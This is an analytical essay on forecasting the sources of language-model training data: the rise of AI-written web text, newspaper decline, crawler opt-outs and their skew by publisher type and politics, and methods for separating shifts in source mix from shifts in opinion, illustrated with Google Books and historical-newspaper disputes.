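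Graphite included only pages with code that identifies them to search engines as articles. Sites that compete for search traffic probably use this code more than others, and they have strong reasons to produce text cheaply, which may explain why Graphite's figure is higher than Pew's. Its detectors missed fewer than 2% of test articles on average, but models had written those articles entirely. As Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit, which makes the boundary between human and AI writing unclear.

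A steady share among new articles is compatible with a rising share among all pages, because new pages keep replacing older, mostly human ones. A simple model of this is:

yearly rise in the total share = turnover × (AI share of new pages − AI share of existing pages)

Turnover here is the fraction of the crawl that new pages replace each year. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of pages entirely in English rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 33% in August 2026, or 10.8 points a year. If half of new pages were AI-written, turnover must have been about 42% a year. In the previous two years the share rose by 6.7 points a year, while the AI share of new articles averaged perhaps 35%, which implies a turnover of only about 26%.

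Turnover may not have risen that much. Some of the recent growth could come from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions and small firms' home pages, or from old pages that their owners have rewritten with a model. Graphite also ignores light AI editing, which Visokay and colleagues count.

Extending the recent trend in a straight line is risky. At 10.8 points a year, AI-written text would pass 50% of English pages in spring 2028, but growth should slow well before then if the plateau Graphite reported holds and applies to other kinds of page.

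The date of the training data matters for the same reason. Visokay and colleagues' growth rate implies that about 11% of pages contained AI-written text in January 2025, shortly after the last crawl in Olmo 3's training data. Most of the crawls in that data are older and would have contained less. Training data that includes crawls up to the end of 2026 will contain considerably more AI-written text than Olmo 3's, even if people stop publishing it now.

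### Words and readers

Models train on words, so a long page has more influence than a short one. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI-written text, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. If short, medium and long pages average 100, 220 and 900 words, about 28% of all words would be on pages that contain AI-written text. Part of the difference between long and short pages may come from the detector, which could find AI writing more easily in longer texts. The statistical model assumes that the detection rate doesn't depend on length.

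People will have written some of the words on those pages. In one set of essays and scientific texts that people wrote with a model's help, the model typically produced 77% of the text. If models also produced 77% of the text on the flagged pages, they would have written about 22% of the web's words. Many flagged pages are probably entirely AI-written, so the real figure may be higher.

The share of AI-written text that people read is probably lower than the share of pages. Visokay and colleagues use PageRank, which measures how often someone following links at random would land on a site. The most central tier holds 4.2% of pages, averaged over all the crawls, but would receive 30.2% of these visits. Weighting each tier by visits instead of pages gives an AI-written share between 16% and 21%. Real readers don't follow links at random, and many arrive through search engines. Graphite reports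 that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects that they get less traffic, but did not measure this.

A model learns from an AI-written page that nobody visits just as it would from any other page, if the page gets through the developer's filters. Readership matters to a forecast mainly because a popular page can also influence what people write next.

### Newspapers

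The Medill journalism school at Northwestern University counts local news outlets in the United States each year. According to the latest count, in Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. The number of newspapers has fallen from almost 9,000 in 2004 to about 5,400, including nearly 900 dailies. Closures rose by a quarter from the 136 in the previous count, which also covered 14 months, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). New outlets, most of them digital, offset some of the closures, but only 75 opened in the past year.

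Newspaper employment has fallen faster than the number of newspapers. Fortune (2025), citing Medill's 2025 study, reports that newspapers employed 91,550 people, down 75% from 365,460 in 2005. The number of newspapers fell by roughly 40% over the same period. Only 29% of the country's nearly 42,000 journalists, or about 12,000 people, still worked at newspapers.

The surviving papers therefore have fewer people to cover local affairs. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. A council debate on rent caps in an outlying town may now get no article, although the newspaper still counts as open.

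Counts of newspaper titles and jobs measure text only indirectly. A newspaper can lose half its reporters and still publish as many pages by filling its website with agency stories. A forecaster could instead take a fixed list of newspaper websites, including those of papers that have since closed, and find their pages in Common Crawl's index. Counting the articles dated to each year, and separately those that mention rents, would show whether coverage is shrinking. A newspaper that blocks the crawler would look as if it had stopped publishing, so the forecaster would need to check whether any sites had blocked the crawler before treating a fall in the count as a loss of journalism.

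AI is also changing who writes the articles that remain. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues (2026) of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, far below the shares for new web pages in general. Most of these articles came from small local outlets, which are also the kind that are closing, and both trends reduce the amount of local reporting that people write.

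Changes in vocabulary provide evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, cut news sentences in half, had a version of GPT-4.1 complete them, and compared its endings with the originals to find the words the model overused. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language in real news text. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their use rose by 15.1% on average, while use of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages and less common in the other eight.

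Converting the increase into a share of AI-written articles requires knowing how much more often these words appear in AI-written news than in human-written news. A 15% rise would take an AI-written share of only 1.7% if they appear ten times as often, but 15% if they appear twice as often. Reporters who have picked up the words from chatbots could also account for some of the rise. Juzek's result supports the view that AI is affecting news writing in many languages, but Russell and colleagues' audit is the better guide to how much news is AI-written.

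### Forums and Wikipedia

We can learn little about forums and social media from the surveys of web pages. Visokay and colleagues could not include sites that require a login or block crawlers, which ruled out many large platforms. They also left out pages shorter than about 80 English words, which removed most posts that have a page of their own. A long discussion thread can be long enough to include, but the detector gives the whole thread a single score, so it may miss one AI-written reply among twenty human ones.

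Wikipedia is easier to study because its articles are long and its edit history is public. Brooks and colleagues (2024) set their detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5 and ran them on new English articles. They present the share flagged as a lower bound because the detectors also miss some AI-written text. Much of the work on Wikipedia is editing existing articles, so a forecaster should also examine the text that editors add each month.

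A forecaster can track activity on Reddit and on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, by counting new posts and active contributors per month from the dates on posts, where a platform still allows it. The number of pages in a crawl is a poor measure of activity because it includes old threads. If a forum with ten million old threads gained a million last year but gains only 100,000 this year, new threads have fallen by 90% even though the forum has more pages than ever.

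A decline in human discussion online affects new subjects first. Threads about rent caps from 2015 can stay in web crawls for years, so models can keep learning from them. If a city proposes an unfamiliar kind of rent cap in 2027, people may discuss it little online, and AI-written pages could make up a much larger share of the next model's training data on it than the web-wide average suggests. Forecasters should therefore measure authorship separately for the topic they are studying, using recent pages.

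## Finding out which text reaches the training data

After estimating who writes public text, a forecaster has to estimate how much of each group's writing developers can collect. A daily newspaper can contribute nothing to the next model if it asks crawlers not to collect its articles, its network provider blocks crawlers, or its articles are behind a paywall. The amount of text available also differs between developers, because some have bought access that others lack.

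### Instructions to crawlers

A robots.txt file can set different rules for different crawlers. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic and CCBot for Common Crawl. Site owners can also list the name Google-Extended to refuse AI training while staying in Google's search results. If a site bars only GPTBot, CCBot can still collect its text, which can then reach every developer that trains on Common Crawl's archive.

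The most detailed count of restricted text is in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective. The paper audited 14,000 web domains that supply three public training sets: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain's robots.txt fully barred at least one crawler from a list of those run by AI developers and web archives. Restricted text rose from about 1% of the three sets' tokens in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. On the largest domains, the restricted share rose from under 3% to 20–33% within a year, and on the news sites among them, from 3% to nearly 45%.

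These figures exceed the loss for any single developer, because a domain counts as restricted if it bars even one crawler. On C4's largest domains, 28% of tokens were restricted. Site owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3% each, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. A forecaster who applied the 28% to a model trained on Common Crawl would overstate the loss by a factor of two.

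Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of all C4 tokens. But Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms, so the terms are a poor guide to what a training set contains.

The Initiative's count stops in April 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched robots.txt from the world's million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully barred GPTBot and 9.5% barred CCBot. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot. The rate was above 14% for news and politics sites but only 4% for shops, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt collects relatively more shop pages than before. These figures are shares of sites rather than tokens and don't directly extend the Initiative's series.

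A scan of robots.txt also misses some ways of opting out, such as tags on individual pages and blocking at the firewall. EU copyright law requires publishers to opt out in machine-readable form, and *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques, including these two.

### Blocks by network providers

A network provider can block a crawler's request before it reaches the website. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on new domains, though owners could change the setting. Cloudflare said it was the first internet infrastructure company to do this (Cloudflare, 2025).

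Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training, which makes it hard for a site to block only the training. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that Cloudflare would block these crawlers too on sites that refused training. Cloudflare then softened the plan, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Since 15 September, site owners have been able to choose a setting that blocks crawlers that only collect training text, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The setting still lets the Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers fetch pages, but adds a robots.txt instruction not to train on them. Whether a page enters a training set then depends on whether the search company follows that instruction. Microsoft plans to support it from early 2027.

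About 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of all sites, then about 3.4% of all sites block AI training through Cloudflare. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that ad-funded domains now block AI training by default, so the blocks are probably more common on newspaper sites than on hobby sites. An ad-funded local paper could drop out of OpenAI's crawl without anyone at the paper having thought about it.

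Google may therefore hold text that its competitors do not. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, estimate that Google has about twice as much access as the leading AI companies. They write for Cloudflare, which sells blocking tools and has campaigned for Google to split its crawler, so their estimate should be read with some caution. It also covers what Google can fetch, which may be more than Google trains on.

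### Paywalls, closed platforms and licences

A crawler without a subscription usually gets only the headline and opening lines of a paywalled article. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls or reading limits on 24.6% of the 2,000 largest domains in the training sets, compared with 1.6% of a random sample. Those domains still supplied 4% to 11% of all tokens, perhaps because many newspapers let visitors read a few articles free. A forecaster should open some of a newspaper's pages in Common Crawl to check whether the articles are complete, since the index can list a page even if its full text is missing.

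Much public argument takes place on platforms that are closed to most crawlers. Reddit signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 and then began blocking crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it. X shows most of its posts only to people who log in, and in 2025 it changed its developer terms to forbid others from training models on its posts. The company behind X also develops Grok and can train on the posts itself. Private groups on WhatsApp and similar services were never open to crawlers. If a tenants' association moves its discussion of rent caps from a public forum to a group chat, its members may write as much as before, but later crawls will not include their new messages.

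The effect of these closures depends on the training set. Longpre and colleagues estimate that forums and social media supplied about 5% of C4's tokens and 15% of Dolma's, so a developer with a mix like Dolma's could lose a larger share of its data.

Licences open publishers' text to AI developers, but only to those who sign them. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti saw the effect of some of these agreements in robots.txt files, where the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for licensing web content, reports that more sites explicitly bar GPTBot than any other AI crawler, and that more sites explicitly admit it than any other.

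In a sample of 11,100 pages, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found twelve robots.txt files that barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, for every one that admitted it, compared with five to one for GPTBot. The training data of an open model that relies on Common Crawl may therefore lose newspapers that a commercial competitor's data keeps, and the two models' source mixes could diverge even if both developers make the same choices about everything else.

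The terms of most licences are private, and some may only allow a developer to quote articles in answers, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a developer trains on every newspaper it has paid.

### Which news sites opt out

Opt-outs could shift a model's values because some kinds of publisher opt out at much higher rates than others. If the rates were equal, the remaining news would be a smaller sample of the same mix, and opt-outs would have little effect on the model's values.

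*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political lean. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023 and 50% in January 2024. Misinformation sites were more likely to have no robots.txt file, and if sites without one are counted as open, the May 2025 figures become 58% and 7%.

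"At least one" is again a generous standard. The rates for particular crawlers are more useful in a forecast:

| Crawler | Million most visited sites, September 2025 | Reputable news, May 2025 | Misinformation, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 10.6% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 9.5% | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Google-Extended | 8.9% | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 9.1% | 42.2% | 3.0% |

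To turn such rates into a source mix, let w be a group's share of what people publish and r the fraction of its text that a crawler can collect. Then

**collected share = w × r / (sum of w × r over all groups)**

Suppose reputable sites write 90% of the articles on a topic and misinformation sites write 10%. At the CCBot rates, r is 0.517 for the first group and 0.969 for the second. Misinformation sites then account for 0.0969 / (0.4653 + 0.0969), or 17%, of the articles Common Crawl collects. Blocking alone has raised their share by 7 percentage points. The calculation assumes that sites with a block publish as much as sites without one. A forecaster can replace that assumption with actual article counts for the sites that matter most.

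Besides using robots.txt, sites can block crawlers by refusing their requests, and misinformation sites look less open once this is tested. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page while posing as ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. Among the sites that turned away Anthropic's crawlers, nearly half of the reputable ones had a matching robots.txt rule, but almost none of the misinformation sites did.

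The extra blocks reduce the volume of text but barely change the mix of sources. If that overlap holds for ClaudeBot in general, about 45% of reputable sites and 72% of misinformation sites were open to it by both tests. In the same example, misinformation would make up 15% of the collected articles, compared with 16% from the robots.txt rates alone, because the extra blocks remove about a quarter of the open sites in each group.

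Opt-outs also differ by political position. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets and found that 58.0% of those rated neutral barred GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. If each group wrote a third of the news, a crawler that obeyed the opt-outs would collect 19% of its articles from neutral outlets, 37% from left-leaning ones and 44% from right-leaning ones. OpenAI's licences with large papers would partly offset this imbalance in its own data.

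The volume of collected news has fallen too. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed all of Common Crawl's separate news archive. The number of articles collected peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and dropped from 2023 onwards. They suggest that publishers' blocks may be connected with the drop but do not claim to have shown it. The peak came before most publishers had blocked CCBot, so something else may have started the decline.

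### The state media audit

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines what opt-outs do inside a real training set by auditing FineWeb, a public training set that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb for articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, and called the resulting collection of 118 million articles WorldStateMedia. They classified the outlets using a database called State Media Monitor, reducing its seven grades of government control to two, government-controlled (such as Russia's RT) and independent (such as the BBC).

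Within English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda into the training data. Yet over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of the whole corpus:

| | 2013 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media as a share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
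| Controlled outlets as a share of state media | 38.6% | 93.1% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets as a share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The share held by controlled outlets grew by about a quarter, while the share held by independent outlets fell by 95%. If the independent outlets had stayed at 0.22%, the controlled share of state media would have reached only 45%. If the controlled outlets had stayed at 0.14% and the independent ones had fallen as they did, it would still have reached 93%. The withdrawal of independent broadcasters therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise in the controlled share.

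Comparing only the two end points also misses a peak. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. By early 2017, state media made up about 0.6% of the corpus and controlled outlets about 0.39%. Their share has since fallen by more than half, so a forecaster who started the comparison in 2017 would report a decline in government-controlled text.

Controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the first crawl of 2024 and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to publishers opting out of crawling, because independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. The timing fits the spread of crawler blocks from mid-2023, but page counts alone can't rule out changes in how Common Crawl chose its pages. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it fetches, so a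 forecaster could check the explanation directly by comparing the date each broadcaster barred CCBot with the date its pages disappeared.

The size of the drop in independent outlets also depends on which year's labels are used. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as government-controlled. The relabeling affects about 9 million of the 79 million English pages. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, and independent outlets fall from about 0.24% of the corpus to 0.03%. That is a loss of 86% instead of 95%, so the conclusion still holds.

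"Controlled" describes a government's hold over an outlet, not the accuracy of its articles. The category includes Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and state-linked media in Singapore and South Africa, both among the largest suppliers of English pages.

State media make up 0.19% of English pages, which is too little to matter for most forecasts. Few state broadcasters write about rent caps in an American town, for example. But they may write much of the available text on a territorial dispute, so a forecaster should measure their share of pages on that dispute, whatever effect the text has on a model's answers. State media also supply a larger share of pages in some languages, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion set.

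Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar loss among news outlets generally. They report that outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% of tokens in FineWeb's first crawl of 2020 to 0.26% in one from 2025. Over the same period, right-wing hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and left-wing from 18.9% to 22.4%. The hyperpartisan percentages are too large to be shares of the whole corpus and presumably refer to a narrower set of pages, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

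### How blocked text still gets in

Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. In tests on the researchers' own servers, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that most AI companies obeyed it but that some crawlers, including Meta's, did not. For a developer that ignores the instructions, r stays close to 1, and forecasters should assume little change in the mix of text. Outsiders can check compliance for Common Crawl, whose archive is public, but seldom for a company's private crawl.

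Text from blocked sites can also reach the training data indirectly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that many sites bar GPTBot but admit ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches a page when someone asks the chatbot about it. If a developer trains on its users' conversations, the training data may include passages from that page. An opt-out also covers only the site that sets it, so crawlers can still collect an aggregator's copy of a blocked article unless the aggregator opts out too.

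Some publishers that block AI crawlers may stop doing so. Blocking reduced news sites' weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton reported by PPC Land. A forecast that assumes blocking will keep rising at the same rate as it has since 2023 doesn't account for this loss of traffic.

Developers could restore much of the missing news by licensing archives, but they may feel little pressure to do so. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) concludes that developers can build capable models from text whose owners have not opted out, though it bases this on models small enough for a university to train. The IETF, an internet standards body, describes a workshop on opt-outs where one AI vendor remarked that "there are plenty of tokens available". Ordinary quality checks also don't reveal the loss. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored FineWeb's text for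 educational value and found that the share passing the usual threshold rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A developer that tracks only capability and quality could replace reporters' articles with other well-written pages and see no reason for concern.

The strongest reason to expect slow change is that developers still train on older crawls. When a newspaper bars Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, its earlier articles stay in the archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from pages that Common Crawl is now barred from collecting. Olmo 3 drew on 104 crawls. If its successor adds 20 more and every crawl contributes equally, a newspaper's share of the total would fall by only 16% (1 − 104/124) even if it were missing from all the new crawls.

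The paper's share is zero from the start on any subject that first arises after the block, such as a 2027 rent-cap proposal.

Developers can also apply opt-outs retroactively. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers checked which sites now bar AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from every earlier crawl as well. English lost more tokens than other languages. Under this policy, a newspaper that bars AI crawlers loses its whole archive from the training data within one model generation, and the 16% in the example becomes 100%.

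## Separating a changed mix of sources from changed opinions

When newspapers close or block crawlers, the average view in the training data can move even if every remaining writer keeps saying the same things. A forecaster can easily mistake that movement for a change in public opinion. Researchers who count words in old books and newspapers have faced this problem for years, and their disputes show that it is hard to avoid.

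A model learns from whatever text it gets, so a change in writers' opinions or in the mix of sources can affect its values. Opinions can keep changing for decades, but once a group of writers has left the corpus, its departure causes no further change in the mix.

### Splitting the change in two

For each group of sources, a forecaster needs its share of the corpus and its stance, which here means the fraction of its passages on a topic that express a given view. Multiplying share by stance and adding up the groups gives the corpus average. Any change in that average then splits into two parts:

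**change in the average = change in shares at fixed stances + change in stances at fixed shares**

Suppose 30% of the passages on rent caps come from news. Of the news passages, 40% favour a cap, and of the others, 60% do. The overall share favouring a cap is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 54%. If news then falls to 10% of the passages, that share rises to 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60%, or 58%, though no author has changed position.

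With two groups, the effect of the mix is the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between their stances, here 20 points × 0.2 = 4 points. A forecaster who mistook those 4 points for a change in opinion might predict another 4 for the next model generation. But news has only 10 points of share left to lose, which could move the average by at most 2 more points. A developer could also bring the average back to 54% by licensing the missing newspapers, which would not work if opinions had really changed.

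The two parts can also cancel. In the last column below, the other writers have become less favourable while news was shrinking:

| | Before | Only the mix changes | Mix and stances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News share of passages | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| News passages favouring a cap | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Other passages favouring a cap | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Corpus average | 54% | 58% | 53.5% |

The average fell by only 0.5 points because the changed mix of sources added 4 points and the changed stances took away 4.5. This calculation uses the old stances to measure the effect of the mix, and the new shares to measure the effect of the stances. Using the new stances and the old shares instead gives +3 and −3.5. Both versions add up to the same total, and averaging them is a reasonable compromise.

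Some sources have a measurable stance in only one period. A newspaper that has closed has no current stance, so the forecaster has to use its old one. For AI-written text, the forecaster has to use the recent stance, because there was too little such text before 2022 to measure.

This method can mistake a change in the mix of sources within a group for a change of opinion. Suppose the "other" sources were half forums, where 70% of passages favour a cap, and half company websites, where 50% do. If forums shrink to a quarter of that group, its average falls from 60% to 55%. The table would show this fall as a change of opinion, even though only the mix had changed. Forecasters should therefore split any large group again and check whether the apparent change of opinion remains.

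Multiplying the change in share by the gap in stance also quickly shows whether a change in the mix is worth pursuing. In the earlier example of crawler blocks, misinformation sites went from 10% to 17% of the collected articles. If their stance on a topic differed from that of reputable sites by 30 points, the average would move by about 2 points, which is a quarter of the default noise floor, before adjusting for sensitivity and survival.

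### One copy of every book

Google has published yearly word counts from millions of scanned books, and many researchers have used them to study cultural history. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) examined what kinds of books these were. Most came from university libraries, and scientific writing made up a growing part of the collection during the twentieth century. One sign of this growth is that the capitalized "Figure", as used in diagram captions, overtook "figure" in the 1960s.

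Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies in two decades and ranked each word by its contribution to the difference. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* reports that between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two largest contributions came from opening and closing brackets. Years made up 19 of the top 30. Scientific papers use both often because they cite other papers by date.

That finding undermined a well-known claim that society now forgets its past more quickly. Earlier researchers had based the claim on mentions of any given year, which peak and then fade, because the fading had become faster. The peaks for successive years also grow higher in the full collection, but not in fiction, where nobody cites papers. Pechenick and colleagues argue that the pattern of fading probably reflects how scientists cite each other.

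Researchers often restrict the analysis to fiction as a precaution, and *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* recommends doing so to check trends found in the main English collection. This check works only if the texts labeled as fiction are fiction. Google's first "English Fiction" collection contained so much medical writing that "patients" was among the words that rose most between the 1950s and the 1980s. The second version, from 2012, has much less mislabeled text.

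Even a clean collection holds roughly one copy of each book, however many people read it. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of the war the name "Lanny" appears more often in the fiction collection than Hitler's name. A historian who used these counts to judge what people in the 1940s were thinking about would be badly misled.

A count of how many texts express each view, regardless of how many people read them, gives a forecaster a fairly good description of what a model will learn from, because training sets also ignore readership. It would be a mistake to treat that count as a measure of public opinion, or to use opinion polls to predict what the next crawl will contain. One company that publishes thousands of AI-written pages about rents could change the mix of views in a crawl even if public opinion stayed the same.

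### A surge of distorted thinking

A sharp dispute over the mix of sources began with a claim about depression. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) searched more than 14 million books in English, Spanish and German for phrases that mark the exaggerated, negative thinking common in depressed people. Therapists and linguists had compiled a list of phrases for each language. The English list had 241, such as "everyone thinks" and "I am a".

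In American books, the phrases declined for most of the twentieth century, reached their lowest point in 1978 and then rose well above earlier levels. The rise began in 1984 in Spanish and in 2007 in German. Bollen and colleagues suggested that societies had shifted towards the language of depression and anxiety, and mentioned social media as a possible cause.

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, replied that the selection of books had changed. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) recounts the argument as Schmidt first made it on Twitter. Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones from publishers, and the mix changed sharply around 2000. The share of fiction grew, and novels are full of phrases about what people think and feel. Publishers also supplied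 reprints of old books, which is probably why the frequency of "thou" and "thee" jumped around 2016.

Bollen and colleagues accept in *Reply to Schmidt et al* (2021) that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculate that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. They also subtracted the fiction collection from the English one, and the phrases' frequency curve hardly changed.

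The 16% is plausible. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021) estimates that fiction grew from about 5% of Google's English data in 1975 to about 35% in recent years. Combined with the 43%, those shares imply a rise of between 14% and 25%, depending on which year's mix counts as "overall".

Other parts of the defence are weaker. Bollen and colleagues say they controlled for changes in the mix by comparing their phrases with 10,000 random sets of phrases. But a random set contains some phrases that novelists favour and others they avoid, so growth in fiction would have little net effect on it. Subtracting the fiction collection leaves in any novels Google failed to label. It also doesn't correct for changes within nonfiction, for example if publishers supplied more memoirs and self-help books than libraries had.

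The original paper also argued that growth in technical writing would have made the phrases rarer, so it could not explain a rise. That is correct, but this growth may explain the earlier decline. The phrases became rarer while science was growing and more common while fiction was growing, so a changing mix could produce the general shape of the American curve, though not obviously its full height. The German curve is harder to explain this way because it peaks after each world war. Changes in the mix probably account for part of the surge, but the published exchange doesn't establish how much.

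Scheffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the disputed paper, then came closer to holding the mix of sources fixed. They tracked words linked to intuition, such as "believe" and "feel", and words linked to rationality, such as "data" and "method". The balance shifted towards intuition from the 1980s within both fiction and nonfiction. The shift was weaker in nonfiction alone than in all English books, as it would be if fiction's share had grown. They found the same shift in the New York Times, which is a single source, although a newspaper's mix can also change if it prints more lifestyle columns and fewer company reports.

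For rent caps, the equivalent is to track a fixed panel of websites. If the same 200 sites have become more favourable to caps, their authors' views have probably changed. If the whole crawl has become more favourable but the panel has not, the likely cause is a change in who is writing.

Some collections make it impossible to separate a changed mix of sources from changed opinions. The news archive that Juzek used to track AI-associated words stores articles as separate sentences in shuffled order. The comparison words control for a general drift in vocabulary, but they can't rule out that outlets which often use "emphasize" became a larger part of the archive.

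### Whose newspapers survive

Holding the mix of sources fixed doesn't show whether that mix was representative. To check, a researcher needs a list of sources from outside the collection. For Victorian Britain, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Whose news?*, compared Charles Mitchell's press directories with the British Newspaper Archive, a digital collection that held about 1,600 titles by 2021, roughly a fifth of those once printed. The directories, first published in 1846, listed each newspaper's price, place and declared politics for advertisers.

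For almost the whole period, Liberal papers' share of the archive is about 10 percentage points higher than their share of the press. Conservative papers are over-represented by less. Neutral and Independent papers are generally under-represented by about 5 points, although together they were the largest group by the 1890s. If half of Liberal papers and a fifth of the others had backed some reform, the excess of Liberal papers would raise apparent support by 3 points.

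The groups also used different words. "Chapel", "Methodist" and "miners" were more typical of Liberal papers, and "diocese", "rector" and "gentry" were more typical of Conservative ones. The Church of England could therefore appear to decline in the archive because the share of Conservative papers fell.

The bias changed as scanning went on. Early projects, which aimed to serve academic researchers, favoured openly political papers. After about a third of the titles, the selection shifted towards Neutral papers, as the archive began to serve people interested in local and family history. Two researchers who downloaded the collection ten years apart could find different politics in the same decade of the nineteenth century, solely because the mix of scanned papers had changed. Successive web crawls can differ in the same way, as the audit of state media in FineWeb showed.

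Counting titles doesn't show how much usable text each group supplies. Scanning software made more errors on cheap newspapers, and on Liberal and Neutral ones, perhaps because of poorer paper and ink. Word counts miss the words that the software misreads, and those words are of little use to a model. Beelen and colleagues conclude that researchers using the archive rely disproportionately on the words of more expensive and conservative papers, even though Liberal titles are the most over-represented.

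### Models trained on the text of one period

If public text shapes a model's outlook, a model trained only on old text should have the outlook of that period. Several groups have now built such models. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) provides 18 historical models and text from nine centuries, with tasks that test whether an alignment method can follow changing human values or predict the next change. These tasks resemble a forecaster's problem, but they treat the historical record as evidence of how morals changed, so any shift in who wrote the surviving texts would be counted as a change in morals.

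Newer projects train models from scratch to keep later knowledge out. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probability that it and other historical models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. The text a model learns from clearly limits what it knows, but this test provides little evidence about what it favours.

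There is less evidence on moral outlook. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) assigned 240 people to talk with either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930, and then predict whether the model would judge certain situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that past generations were more moral than the present one, and talking to Talkie weakened that belief more than talking to GPT-5.5 did.

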